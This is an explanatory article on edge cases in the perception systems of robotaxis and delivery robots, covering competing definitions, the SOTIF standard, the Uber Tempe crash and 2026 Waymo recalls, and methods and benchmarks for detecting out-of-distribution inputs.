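# Edge cases in the perception of automated vehicles and delivery robots, and why they are hard to specify in advance

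## What engineers mean by an edge case

An edge case is a situation that a particular automated system is not prepared for because its training, rules or tests never covered it. The idea matters most for machines that share space with the public, such as driverless robotaxis, which carry passengers through city traffic, and sidewalk delivery robots, which are small wheeled machines that carry food and parcels. Both have to handle whatever they encounter in the street, and no developer has seen all of it beforehand.

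Engineers disagree about what counts as an edge case. Some use the term for extreme conditions, some for unusual combinations of conditions, some for unexpected events, and some for situations missing from the data used to develop the system. The definition determines which failures a developer looks for and which ones a company can attribute to bad luck.

### From sensors to steering

*Connected and automated mobility* (2023), a vocabulary from the British standards body BSI, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that can together perform the driving task on a sustained basis. The survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) separates perception in such a system from the later stages of prediction, planning and control.

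Perception starts with the sensors. Cameras record light and colour. Radar measures distance and speed from the echoes of radio waves it sends out. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points. Many vehicles also carry a detailed map of the streets they serve.

Perception turns these signals into a description of which objects are present, where they are, which space is free, and what the lights and signs show. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019), for example, uses a neural network that sorts every pixel of a camera image into one of 19 classes, including road, pole, traffic sign, sky, person and car. The network computes a score for every class at each pixel and assigns the pixel to the class with the highest score. Prediction then estimates where the moving objects will go next. Planning picks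 a path and a speed, and control operates the steering and brakes.

The planner's only information about the street is this description. If perception leaves out a child, even a faultless planner will drive on as though the child were not there. Some newer designs train a single "end-to-end" network to handle most of the stages, which blurs the boundaries between them, but such a network depends at least as heavily on its training data.

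Developers state the conditions in which a system may operate, including roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Engineers call this set of conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. A robotaxi's ODD might cover the streets of one city, up to a certain speed, in any weather except snow. Connected Automated Driving's *Glossary*, a European reference list, has a separate term, "current operational domain", for the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. When these fall outside the ODD, the system should detect this and either stop driving or hand over control. An edge case is often harder to deal with because it can arise well inside the ODD, in conditions the developer has declared fit for driving.

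Engineers train a perception model by collecting images, attaching the correct labels, and adjusting the network until its outputs match them. The network learns statistical regularities of that collection, not written rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Phil Koopman, an engineer with about 30 years in self-driving safety, gives a simple example in his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, in which the training data forms two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. A damp road after the rain has stopped lies between them, and the model may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far from both, so the model has no basis for any response. Machine-learning engineers call such inputs out-of-distribution because they differ from the training data.

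Koopman adds the less obvious problem that dry pavement is occasionally slippery from spilled oil or sand. The dry-day data was meant to cover such patches, and they are missing only because they are too rare to have turned up in the sample. There are very many different rare conditions like this, and together they account for a large share of the risk, a pattern engineers call a "heavy tail".

### The competing definitions

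Companies wanted a common language for testing automated vehicles, and in June 2019 the German standards institute DIN and the engineering society SAE International announced a bilingual set of terms, DIN SAE SPEC 91381 (DIN, 2019). *Proceedings of workshop on Edge cases* (Kalisvaart, Svanberg and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the spec's definition of an edge case as a scenario in which "extreme values or even the very presence of one or more parameters" challenge the system's capabilities. A parameter is anything that can vary in the description of a scene, such as rainfall, sun angle or a pedestrian's height.

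BSI defines an edge case more narrowly, as a single rare but plausible parameter value. It calls a rare but plausible combination of two or more values a "corner case". Rahmani and colleagues report the same distinction from earlier work by Vater and others. In their example, exceptionally low visibility would be an edge case, while moderate rain on a curved road with dense traffic and sudden braking would be a corner case.

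Engineers do not consistently follow this distinction between edge cases and corner cases. BSI's corner-case entry requires only that the *combination* be rare, whereas the note under its edge-case entry describes a corner case as a combination of rare *values*. A rare combination of everyday elements therefore meets the first definition but not the second. Neurohr (2021), presenting a German research project, called a scene with two moving cars and a parked one an "edge case" because 17 contributing factors came together in it, but in BSI's vocabulary it is clearly a corner case. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, notes that many authors treat the two terms as synonyms.

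A less visible but more important difference is whether the definition mentions the system. In the January 2020 version of BSI's *Corner case* (2020), each value had to lie within the system's capabilities, and the combination had to challenge those capabilities. By June of that year, BSI had removed the mention of the system, so the definition described only the world. A test engineer can conveniently use the June version to list conditions without knowing which vehicle will face them, but it doesn't indicate whether a given vehicle will fail. The DIN and SAE definitions include the system.

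In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) instead define an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention before the system can handle it safely. The design process has missed the situation, but it will occur often enough in a fully deployed fleet to be a problem. They give the example of an iced-over road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Designers should expect each of these conditions, so the combination is a corner case. It becomes an edge case only if the combination affects the system's behaviour in some new way. A situation stops being an edge case once engineers have identified and handled it, so a finished list would contain only former edge cases. Rahmani and colleagues adopt a version of this definition that also covers novel situations. Electric scooters, for example, were an edge case when they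 first appeared on the streets, even though they soon became common.

Bolte and colleagues put surprise at the centre. They propose that a corner case exists when there is a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern driving system cannot predict. Their proposed detector works through the three conditions in turn:

- A network receives several consecutive video frames, predicts the next one, and subtracts it from the frame that the camera actually records. A large difference means that something unexpected has happened.
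- The pixel-sorting network described above shows what kind of object is involved.
- The detector checks whether the object is somewhere that matters for the vehicle's path.

An aircraft that suddenly enters the picture is unpredictable but irrelevant to driving, and so is a distant pedestrian behaving erratically. The prediction test rests on the large assumption that a driving system will handle whatever it can predict. A sofa lying still in the lane may be easy to predict from one frame to the next but belong to none of the network's 19 classes. In this first version, Bolte and colleagues also counted only movable classes, such as people, cars and bicycles, as relevant, which would exclude the sofa for that reason too.

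The most recent proposals look to the training data. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that earlier catalogues list scenes that *people* find difficult. One such catalogue includes the traffic jam as an anomaly, although, as they point out, certain systems from BMW and Daimler operate exclusively in traffic jams. Their own definition is mathematical. Let P be the distribution of the training data, x a new sensor reading and y its correct label. The reading is a corner case if and only if

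P(x, y) ≈ 0,

that is, if the training data contains practically nothing like it. They separate two types. In a *semantic* corner case an unfamiliar object appears in part of an otherwise familiar image, such as an aeroplane when the training set had none. In a *covariate* corner case the objects are familiar but the whole image looks different, as in fog. It follows that a developer can abolish a corner case by adding suitable examples to the training set.

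This definition is the cleanest, and the only one that someone could in principle compute for a given system. However, someone has to choose a threshold for "approximately zero." The definition also includes harmless novelties, since an unusual object far from the road may be as absent from the data as one in the lane. Rahmani and colleagues would call the distant object an anomaly, not an edge case. The definition can also miss familiar dangers, such as a child who may run out from behind a parked car. The data can cover this risk amply, but the situation is still difficult because the sensors cannot yet detect the child. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge such cases and leave the treatment of events over time to later work.

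Koopman's 2026 essay takes the data-based view that edge cases are things under-represented in the training data or missing from it, including common objects that happened to be absent where the developer collected the data. He also holds that, unless the equipment was defective, a vehicle that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case. He expects objections, and a good one is that if every mistake proves a gap in the data, the definition cannot distinguish such a gap from a badly designed planner. The 2019 wording of Koopman, Kane and Black works better here because it allows an edge case to expose a defect in requirements, design or implementation.

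### A child in a yellow raincoat

Koopman opens his essay by asking whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. For example, the child might be standing near the kerb on a wet evening, with brake lights and a traffic signal reflecting off the road.

The combination of rain, a child, a yellow coat and red lights is probably not an edge case under BSI's definition, because none of these is rare on its own. It could count under the DIN and SAE wording, because the presence of the reflections is enough if they challenge the system. Someone has to test the system to find out whether they do.

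The scene fits the description of a corner case well because its elements are ordinary but their combination is less so. For Koopman, Kane and Black, whether it is also an edge case depends on whether the combination changes how the system behaves. If a vehicle detects the child and slows down without any special design work, the scene is a corner case but not an edge case for that vehicle.

For Bolte and colleagues, the coat hardly matters. The child is a relevant object and the kerb is a relevant place, so whether the scene is an edge case depends on how the child moves. The child is predictable while standing still but may not be when jumping at a puddle. Their detector could miss this case, though, because it relies on the pixel-sorting network to recognise the child as a person. If that network labelled the yellow coat "traffic sign", the detector would treat the child as irrelevant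 and give no warning.

Under the data-based definitions, whether the scene is an edge case depends on the training set. It is not one if the set includes many children in yellow raincoats on wet evenings, but it is one if the data come from a sunny city, even when the child stands still in full view. In the terms of Schmidt and colleagues, it could be semantic (a person in unfamiliar clothing), covariate (rain and reflections alter the entire image) or both. Koopman reports that his own team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The system had apparently never been trained on rain or construction zones, the two settings where people wear yellow.

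So the same child is an edge case for one vehicle and an ordinary pedestrian for another, depending on their training sets. Edge cases also differ between sensors. In the workshop that Kalisvaart and colleagues record, Sami Koskinen of the Finnish research centre VTT observed that an edge case for lidar may not be one for radar, and vice versa. Red reflections on wet asphalt can interfere with a camera's detection of signals and brake lights, but radar does not register colour.

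For the same reason, how strange something looks to a person is a poor guide to whether it is an edge case. Ed Olson, the chief executive of the robotaxi company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that general-purpose vision software does "a pretty good job" with odd sights such as a person walking down the street with a disco ball. Koopman, Kane and Black give the opposite example of a light haze that drivers would find unremarkable but that makes perception fail. Koopman's later examples of common things that a training set can lack include heavy parkas in summer, shorts in winter and ice cream trucks in winter. The gaps also depend on place, so a system trained on one city's streets in one season has different gaps when it moves to another city or season.

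The 70 to 80 participants in the 2021 workshop agreed that a shared library of edge cases would benefit everyone. The organisers wanted cases that do not depend on one vehicle model, but conceded that this will not always be possible. A library can hold situations that have caused at least one system to fail, but someone has to test a particular vehicle to find out whether an entry is an edge case for it.

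### Triggering conditions and the four areas of SOTIF

ISO 21448, the main safety standard for this problem, does not define an edge case numerically. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when nothing is broken (ISO, 2022). For example, a camera system may work exactly as built and still miss a child. An older series, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip or a software error, which need a different kind of analysis.

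ISO calls the underlying weakness a *functional insufficiency*. Either the specification is inadequate because nobody wrote a requirement that covers the situation, or the performance is inadequate because a component cannot handle it. Such a weakness can exist in a vehicle for a long time without consequence. A *triggering condition* is the specific condition of a scenario that activates it.

The raincoat example shows how these links connect. The functional insufficiency is that the perception network was never trained on yellow rainwear, and the triggering condition is the coat. The network then fails to detect the child as a pedestrian, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. The hazardous behaviour is that the vehicle passes the kerb without slowing. Harm occurs only if the child steps out and neither the vehicle nor a person regains control in time. Another sensor may break the chain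 earlier, but only if it has different weaknesses. The software vendor itemis notes that a second camera of the same type duplicates the performance limit of the first.

It is more exact to call the coat the triggering condition and the whole situation, for that vehicle, the edge case. Rahmani and colleagues instead call edge cases prime examples of triggering conditions.

SOTIF also sorts all scenarios along two lines, according to whether the developers know of them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. That gives four areas:

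| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian on a marked crossing in daylight, which the vehicle handles | Yellow rainwear, after tests have exposed the weakness and before engineers have fixed it |
| **Unknown** | A disco ball that nobody thought to test and that causes no trouble | Yellow rainwear, before anyone has noticed the weakness |

Engineers try to shrink the two hazardous areas. They use testing and analysis to move scenarios from unknown to known, then make the known hazardous ones safe by changing the design or tightening the operating limits. An edge case, as Koopman, Kane and Black use the term, starts in the lower right-hand cell and leaves it when engineers find it.

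The two rows require different kinds of proof. According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, published by the automotive standards organisation ASAM, developers must prove that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and show that it is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unknown and unsafe ones. A developer can do the first scenario by scenario, but the second is a claim about scenarios nobody has listed, and the standard gives no procedure for finding them. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, wrote that no mature method yet existed for identifying triggering conditions systematically.

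### The quarrel over the label

People outside engineering also use the term, and Koopman complains that public relations staff too often use "edge case" to deflect attention from an embarrassing news story by suggesting that a rare event matters little for safety. He describes the argument that follows online whenever a video of a robotaxi's blunder circulates. Supporters call the situation rare and ask for patience, other people reply that it has happened to them, and the supporters answer that nobody was hurt. This is one experienced observer's impression, and he names no company. Still, if "edge case" means "rare event", calling a failure an edge case already makes it sound less serious.

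School buses show how far the meanings of "edge case" have diverged. In an article about the robotaxi company Waymo's trouble around school buses, Tech Brew wrote that many such incidents are not edge cases because the situations are relatively common. By Koopman's definition, a school bus is an edge case for any vehicle whose training did not cover it well enough, and the omission is worse because school buses are common. A critic and an engineer may therefore disagree about whether an incident was an edge case while agreeing on all the facts.

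Koopman's reply to the excuse holds however "edge case" is defined. He argues that in a system that can kill people, severity matters more than frequency, and that a near miss is still a safety problem because similar events will eventually hurt someone as the fleet grows. Whether the developer should have handled the situation beforehand is a fair but separate question. In his view, any edge case demands an immediate response that limits the risk and a later response from the engineers, so a company that can show both is not using the term as an excuse.

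The term still has a legitimate use, which Koopman, Kane and Black describe. They doubt that anyone can ever show that all edge cases have been found, so the developer of an immature system needs to argue that the remaining ones will do little harm. One possible argument is that the developer will monitor the fleet closely, report unusual situations, and act on near misses before similar situations cause a loss. This argument depends on problems affecting one vehicle at a time, but they will often affect many at once. A storm can cover a whole city, and a Halloween costume that one car fails to recognize can cause the same failure in every car with the same software that evening, before anyone has time to write a fix.

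## How an unfamiliar scene becomes a wrong output

A camera image goes through several stages of processing before the planner receives a description of the street, and an unfamiliar scene can cause an error at any of them. Glare can ruin the signal before any software processes it. The network can misclassify an object, or the tracker can lose the object's history. A system can also recognise every object correctly and still misinterpret the situation. These errors need different repairs, so engineers first have to find where a failure began.

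### Five levels of corner case

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts the situations that trouble camera-based perception into five levels, using "corner case" in the broad sense of Bolte and colleagues. The levels run from single pixels to events that unfold over many images, in order of how hard they should be, in theory, for software to detect.

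| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The values the camera delivers | Overexposure at the end of a tunnel; a leaf on the windscreen; dead pixels |
| Domain | The look of the whole surroundings | Heavy snow; the countryside, for a system that knows only cities; traffic on the left after the Channel Tunnel |
| Object | One thing unlike those in the training data | A bear in a residential street; a person with a wheeled walker |
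| Scene | Familiar things in an odd place or an odd number | A fallen tree on the road; a demonstration; extra signs around a construction site |
| Scenario | The course of events over several images | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer; a car changing lanes without indicating |

Scenario-level edge cases fall into three kinds, which differ in danger and familiarity. Overtaking a cyclist is "risky" because it can end in a collision, even though the system has seen it before. Joining a freeway is "novel" if the training data never included it, but Breitenstein and colleagues do not count it as especially dangerous. A person who suddenly walks in front of the car is "anomalous", meaning both unfamiliar and dangerous.

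Breitenstein and colleagues also list the traffic jam that Schmidt and colleagues object to, calling it a rush-hour "collective anomaly". The complaint that such levels ignore the training data is fair for the jam, but several other examples do mention the data. The freeway entry, for instance, counts as novel only because the imagined training set had lane changes and turns but no entries. The levels are better read as kinds of unusualness, and someone still has to check a given system's training data to learn whether an example is unusual for it.

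Schmidt and colleagues then fit the levels into their own two types. Pixel and domain cases become covariate, because the whole image changes, and object cases become semantic. The scene level is harder to classify. A tree lying in the road is a familiar object, and a network that does not use location will recognise it, so they conclude that there is no corner case. But a network that has learned to associate trees with roadsides may treat the same tree as unknown. This is a problem for their definition, which mentions only the training data, because two networks trained on identical images can still classify the tree differently.

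### Losing the signal

When a car turns west at sunset or meets badly adjusted headlights, many of the camera's pixels reach their maximum value, and a pedestrian in front of the glare leaves no trace in that part of the image. No later stage can recover the pedestrian from that image. An earlier frame or another type of sensor might help, although other sensors also miss things. Laser pulses, for example, can pass through glass, so a delivery robot that relies on them may miss the wall of a glazed bus shelter.

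A leaf on the windscreen is less of a problem because it covers a small area. It also stays in the same part of the image while the street moves past, so software can detect it fairly easily.

Unlike glare, snow leaves the kerb, the parked cars and the people visible to the camera, but it changes their edges and colours so that they no longer match the patterns the network learned. More training images from winter can fix this. With glare, adding thousands of overexposed images to the training set would stop overexposure from being a corner case under the definition of Schmidt and colleagues, but the pedestrian would still be invisible. At best, the network could learn to mark washed-out regions as unreliable, which would give the planner a reason to slow down.

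### Why a system missed people in yellow

Even with a good signal, the perception system has to find objects and classify them. Many detectors draw a box around anything that might be an object, compute a score for each class, and discard the box if no score is high enough. Such a detector can therefore give a person the wrong label, or score every class so low that it leaves the person out of its output.

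Koopman's team found that a detector had trouble with people in yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction zones. Koopman does not describe how the network works internally, but the general mechanism is well understood. Suppose that nearly all the pedestrians in a training set wear black, grey or blue, and that bright yellow appears mostly on signs, vehicles and road markings. Training reinforces any feature that separates the classes in that set, so the network learns to recognise people partly by colour. When a road worker appears in a yellow jacket, the worker's shape raises the score for "person" and the jacket lowers it. If the total falls below the cut-off, the detector discards the bounding box and the planner treats the space as empty.

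The team inferred from the pattern of failures that missing data was the cause. A developer could test this explanation by recolouring the clothing in the failed images and changing nothing else. If the detector finds the same people once their jackets are blue, the colour was responsible. If it still misses them, the cause may be the reflective strips, the bent posture of someone digging, or the cones around them, and adding a few thousand pictures of yellow raincoats would not help much.

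An average score can hide such a weakness. If 1 pedestrian in 500 in a test set wears yellow and the system misses every one, its overall detection rate falls by only 0.2 percentage points. If the test images come from the same sunny drives as the training images, nobody in them wears yellow and the rate doesn't fall at all. The people at risk include road workers, who wear yellow so that drivers will see them.

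Schmidt and colleagues classify both unfamiliar examples of a known class and entirely new classes as semantic corner cases, but the two call for different fixes. A developer can train the network on more examples of people to help it recognize an unusual-looking person, but handling a bear may require adding a new class, or at least giving the system a way to report an obstacle it cannot identify.

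### How a change of label erased a path

Because a single image cannot show where a pedestrian is heading, a tracker links the detections in successive images into one object with a history. Prediction then uses that history to estimate where the object will be a few seconds later. The best-known failure at this stage occurred in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

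In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash. The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph and was roughly 110 metres away. Firm braking (7 metres per second squared) stops a car from that speed in about 28 metres. The system had detected the pedestrian in ample time to stop, but it kept changing how it classified her.

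| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it assigned no goal to an object labelled "other". Herzberg was walking steadily across the road towards the car's lane, and a straight line through her recorded positions would have shown this. But her label changed repeatedly, and each time the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

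A tracker can avoid the fault by storing an object's past positions separately from its classification. It can then estimate the object's speed and direction even when it can't classify the object.

More training data might have made the labels more stable, but it could not have fixed the design, which the NTSB found made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. In SOTIF terms, the specification was inadequate as well as the performance. The NTSB identified the immediate cause of the crash as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's procedures. Those findings concern why nobody caught the system's error, and the perception log shows how the error arose.

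### The officer behind the traffic

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, even when the repair is only a software update. Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says each recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet.

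Recall 26E087 concerns people who direct traffic by hand. The filing, as TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* recounts it, describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police officers were controlling the traffic:

1. An officer signalled to the approaching Waymo car to stop, and it stopped completely at the line.
2. While it waited, cross traffic came between the car and the officer.
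3. The intersection then appeared clear, and the car drove into it.
4. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

The car had detected the officer, recognized the gesture and followed it. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, Waymo concluded that the system did not adequately maintain a traffic controller's command while something temporarily hid the controller. Waymo linked only this collision to the fault.

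A detector that examines one image at a time would have had little chance of catching the problem. Just before the car moved off, the intersection looked empty and no officer in the car's view was giving a signal, neither of which is unusual. The scene was dangerous because an instruction the car had received earlier still applied. Schmidt and colleagues leave this kind of case to later work.

The software has to remember the officer's command and judge when it no longer applies. If the command never expires, the car will wait at the line long after the officer has left. If it expires after a few seconds, a slow truck blocking the camera's view can cause the same crash. When the camera loses sight of the officer, the system has to work out why. A truck that has just crossed the line of sight is evidence that the officer is still there, while an officer last seen walking towards a patrol car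 has probably finished. Human drivers make this judgement without noticing it, but developers have to build it in or train the system to make it.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of Waymo's report to the regulator, probably describes the same collision, although the published version leaves out the day. It places the crash in Austin, Texas, at 10:01 on a cloudy morning in May. An officer had directed the other car into the intersection. The two cars touched at about 8 mph, nobody reported an injury, and tow trucks removed both vehicles. Waymo recorded that its car was within its operational design domain, so this edge case arose in conditions the company had approved for driving.

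If the two accounts describe the same event, the crash report leaves out the signal to stop and the blocked view. It describes the Waymo car stopping, waiting until the cross traffic had cleared, and then proceeding. Someone searching crash reports for edge cases would probably classify it as a misjudged gap, and would miss the fault that led to a recall of the whole fleet.

Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, according to TecnoAndroid, and The Straits Times gives 6 November as the day it finished.

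The other recall that day involved a scene-level edge case. Waymo cars had entered closed freeway lanes, which Tiền Phong describes as blocked by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Cones are among the most familiar objects on the road, but a perception system can label each one correctly without recognizing that a row of them closes the lane. Breitenstein and colleagues include a similar scene, in which cones direct drivers around an oil spill that is no longer visible.

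A system can also perceive a hazard correctly and respond badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which the car might detect water on a flooded road and slow down but not stop.

### Why a classifier can be confident and wrong

Networks often give high confidence scores to unfamiliar inputs because of the way their last step calculates the score. If these scores were reliably low, the planner could slow the vehicle down whenever the network's output was doubtful.

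For each class k, the network computes a raw number z_k, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

In a network with only three classes, a child in a yellow raincoat might produce a logit of 2 for "person", 7 for "traffic sign" and 1 for "car". Softmax then gives "traffic sign" a value of about 0.99. This value only reflects how the classes compare with one another, so it shouldn't be read as 99% certainty that the object is a sign. The formula has no option for "none of these", so the three values would add up to 1 even if the camera were pointed at a bear.

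Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 5 from each gives −3, 2 and −4, but the softmax values stay the same, so the apparent certainty is still 99% even though the evidence for every class is much weaker.

Training does not correct this, because it pushes the network to give the right class a high value on the training images but does not penalize high values on other images. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data* (Hein et al., 2019) proves that a common type of network can become more confident as an input moves further from the training data. Far from that data, the network's logits grow roughly in proportion to the distance. If the three logits in the example double to 4, 14 and 2, the value for "traffic sign" rises from 0.99 to 0.99995.

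Engineers can calibrate a network, which means adjusting it so that about 90% of the objects it labels with 90% confidence are labeled correctly. The calibration holds only for scenes like those they used to make the adjustment. A network calibrated on dry streets can be badly overconfident in snow.

### Scoring how familiar an input is

Researchers therefore give each input a separate score for familiarity and compare it with a threshold. Schmidt and colleagues write the rule as follows, where δ(x) is the score of input x and λ is the threshold:

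δ(x) ≥ λ: familiar
δ(x) < λ: out-of-distribution

The simplest score is the largest softmax value, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) proposed as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*:

δ(x) = max_k p_k

Rejecting outputs whose highest class score falls below a threshold requires no extra training and almost no computing time. It works when a strange object splits the network's scores between several classes, so that the highest is perhaps 0.4. It fails on the raincoat because the score of 0.99 is above any sensible threshold.

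Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, put back the information that softmax throws away. They define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −T · log Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

and use δ(x) = −E(x) as the score. T is a constant called the temperature, which is often simply 1. For the logits 2, 7 and 1 the score is about 7.0, and for −3, 2 and −4 it is about 2.0. The two inputs have identical softmax values, but a threshold of 5 would separate them. Energy still depends on the logits, though. If the yellow coat produces a large logit for "traffic sign", the energy score will also rate the child as familiar.

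A distance score uses an earlier stage of the network. Before it computes the logits, the network turns an image into a long list of numbers, φ(x), that summarises its features. Similar images should get similar lists, so one can measure how far a new image lies from its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set:

δ(x) = −‖φ(x) − φ(x_(k))‖

An image with no close neighbours gets a low score. This score comes closest to measuring whether the training data contained anything similar, and Schmidt and colleagues use it to look for covariate cases such as fog. They also try a version that needs less computation, which describes the training images with a few bell-shaped clusters and checks whether the new image lies in any of them. Both versions measure similarity using the features the network has learned. If it has learned to ignore a difference that matters, two very different scenes can have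 almost the same list of features.

For unfamiliar objects, Schmidt and colleagues score every pixel separately and group the uncertain ones into objects. Their networks estimate how much evidence there is for each class, which they write as κ_k, and compute the uncertainty from the total over all K classes:

u = K / Σ_k κ_k

If there are 19 classes and each has a value of 1, the network has no evidence for any class and u is 1. If the total of these values rises to 190 because a pixel closely resembles cars in the training set, u falls to 0.1. Softmax has no equivalent of this total.

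Breitenstein and colleagues also describe reconstruction methods, in which a network learns to compress ordinary street images and rebuild them, on the assumption that it will rebuild strange ones less accurately. The score is the difference between the original and the copy. The group considers reconstruction usable at all five levels. Prediction methods, such as the frame-by-frame detector of Bolte and colleagues, suit the scenario level. Other methods learn a confidence score during training. Some of these use three thresholds: one for accepting an input, one for rejecting it, and a distance rule for anything in between.

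All these methods need someone to choose λ. A strict threshold catches more unfamiliar scenes and stops the car more often for familiar ones.

### What the benchmarks measure

One measure researchers use to compare detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Suppose three familiar images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The familiar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

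FPR95 is a detector's false positive rate when it detects 95% of its targets, so lower is better. In tests on road scenes, it is usually the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags by mistake when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Work on general image classification often reverses this, measuring the share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepts when it is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones, so figures from the two fields are not comparable.

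Chan and colleagues (2021) built *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a widely used road benchmark. Its anomaly track has 100 test images, each with at least one object outside the standard driving classes, such as an animal or an odd vehicle. The largest-softmax score had an FPR95 of about 72% on this track, meaning that at the threshold that detected 95% of the anomalous pixels, about 72% of the ordinary pixels were flagged too.

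Later methods did much better. *RbA* (Nayal and colleagues, 2023) treats a pixel as unknown when the network scores it low for every known class. Its FPR95 on the same track was about 16%, and fell to about 5% after further training on images with foreign objects pasted in.

That last improvement probably overstates how well the detector would find something that nobody thought to include in its training. Schmidt and colleagues point out that most methods of this type rely on unusual examples during training. The benchmark's unusual objects may resemble the pasted-in animals the detector was trained on. Prior2Former, a 2025 model from an overlapping group of researchers, uses no such examples. Its developers reported the best ranking among methods without them on OoDIS, a benchmark that requires a detector to separate individual unknown objects.

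Tests for fog and other changes to a whole image are less mature. In 2025 Schmidt and colleagues found no benchmark for detecting when an entire scene is unfamiliar to a network that labels pixels. They made one by adding artificial fog to Lost and Found, a set of images of small road obstacles, so they could test unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar weather together. They report strong performance, but artificial fog is a more controlled test than real conditions such as a wet evening with a dirty lens.

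Another approach uses vision-language models, which learn from enormous numbers of captioned pictures and can therefore match part of an image to words outside a driving dataset's classes. In *VL4AD*, Zhong and colleagues (2024) added such a model to existing anomaly detectors and described possible unknown objects in written prompts instead of collecting pictures of them. They reported results competitive with other methods on the usual benchmarks.

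Such a model can probably identify the bear. The child in the yellow raincoat is a harder test, because a model trained on millions of captioned pictures can recognize a raincoat and has no basis for flagging the child as unusual. But the car's own perception network may never have been trained on a raincoat, and the developer needs to find that network's gaps. Here the broad model is more useful as a check on the driving network's output. If it detects a person where the driving network detects a traffic sign, the disagreement is a warning, even if neither model rates the scene as unfamiliar.

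### One real alarm in 5,300

Even a good FPR95 can mean very little on the road, because nearly every scene there is ordinary. Suppose that 1 scene in 100,000 is truly novel, and that a detector catches 95% of the novel scenes and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. The 1 in 100,000 is only an assumption for the sake of the example. Over 10 million scenes:

- 100 scenes are novel, and the detector catches 95 of them.
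- 9,999,900 scenes are ordinary, and the detector raises an alarm on about 500,000 of them.

At a false alarm rate of 5%, about 1 alarm in 5,300 is real. If the car checks one scene per second, it has three false alarms a minute and meets a novel scene about once in 28 hours of driving. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000. AUROC and FPR95 don't reflect this problem because neither depends on how rare novel scenes are. The benchmark with a strange object in all 100 of its images is very different from ordinary traffic, where such objects are rare. Its rates also count pixels rather than scenes, so a 5% false alarm rate can mean about 100,000 wrongly flagged pixels in a two-megapixel image.

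Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but by much less than it would if the errors in successive images were independent. With independent errors, a rule that required three alarms would cut the false alarm rate to 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and would still catch 86% of the novel scenes. About 1 alarm in 16 would then be real. But successive images of the same street are nearly identical, so a puddle that triggers a false alarm once will usually trigger another a moment later. Waiting for more alarms also delays the response.

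Uber's engineers had faced a version of this problem before the Tempe crash. Their developmental system produced false alarms, so to avoid needless emergency manoeuvres they made it wait one second after detecting a hazard before reacting. According to the NTSB, that delay began 1.2 seconds before the impact. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, the car sounded an alert and began to slow. It struck Herzberg at 39 mph.

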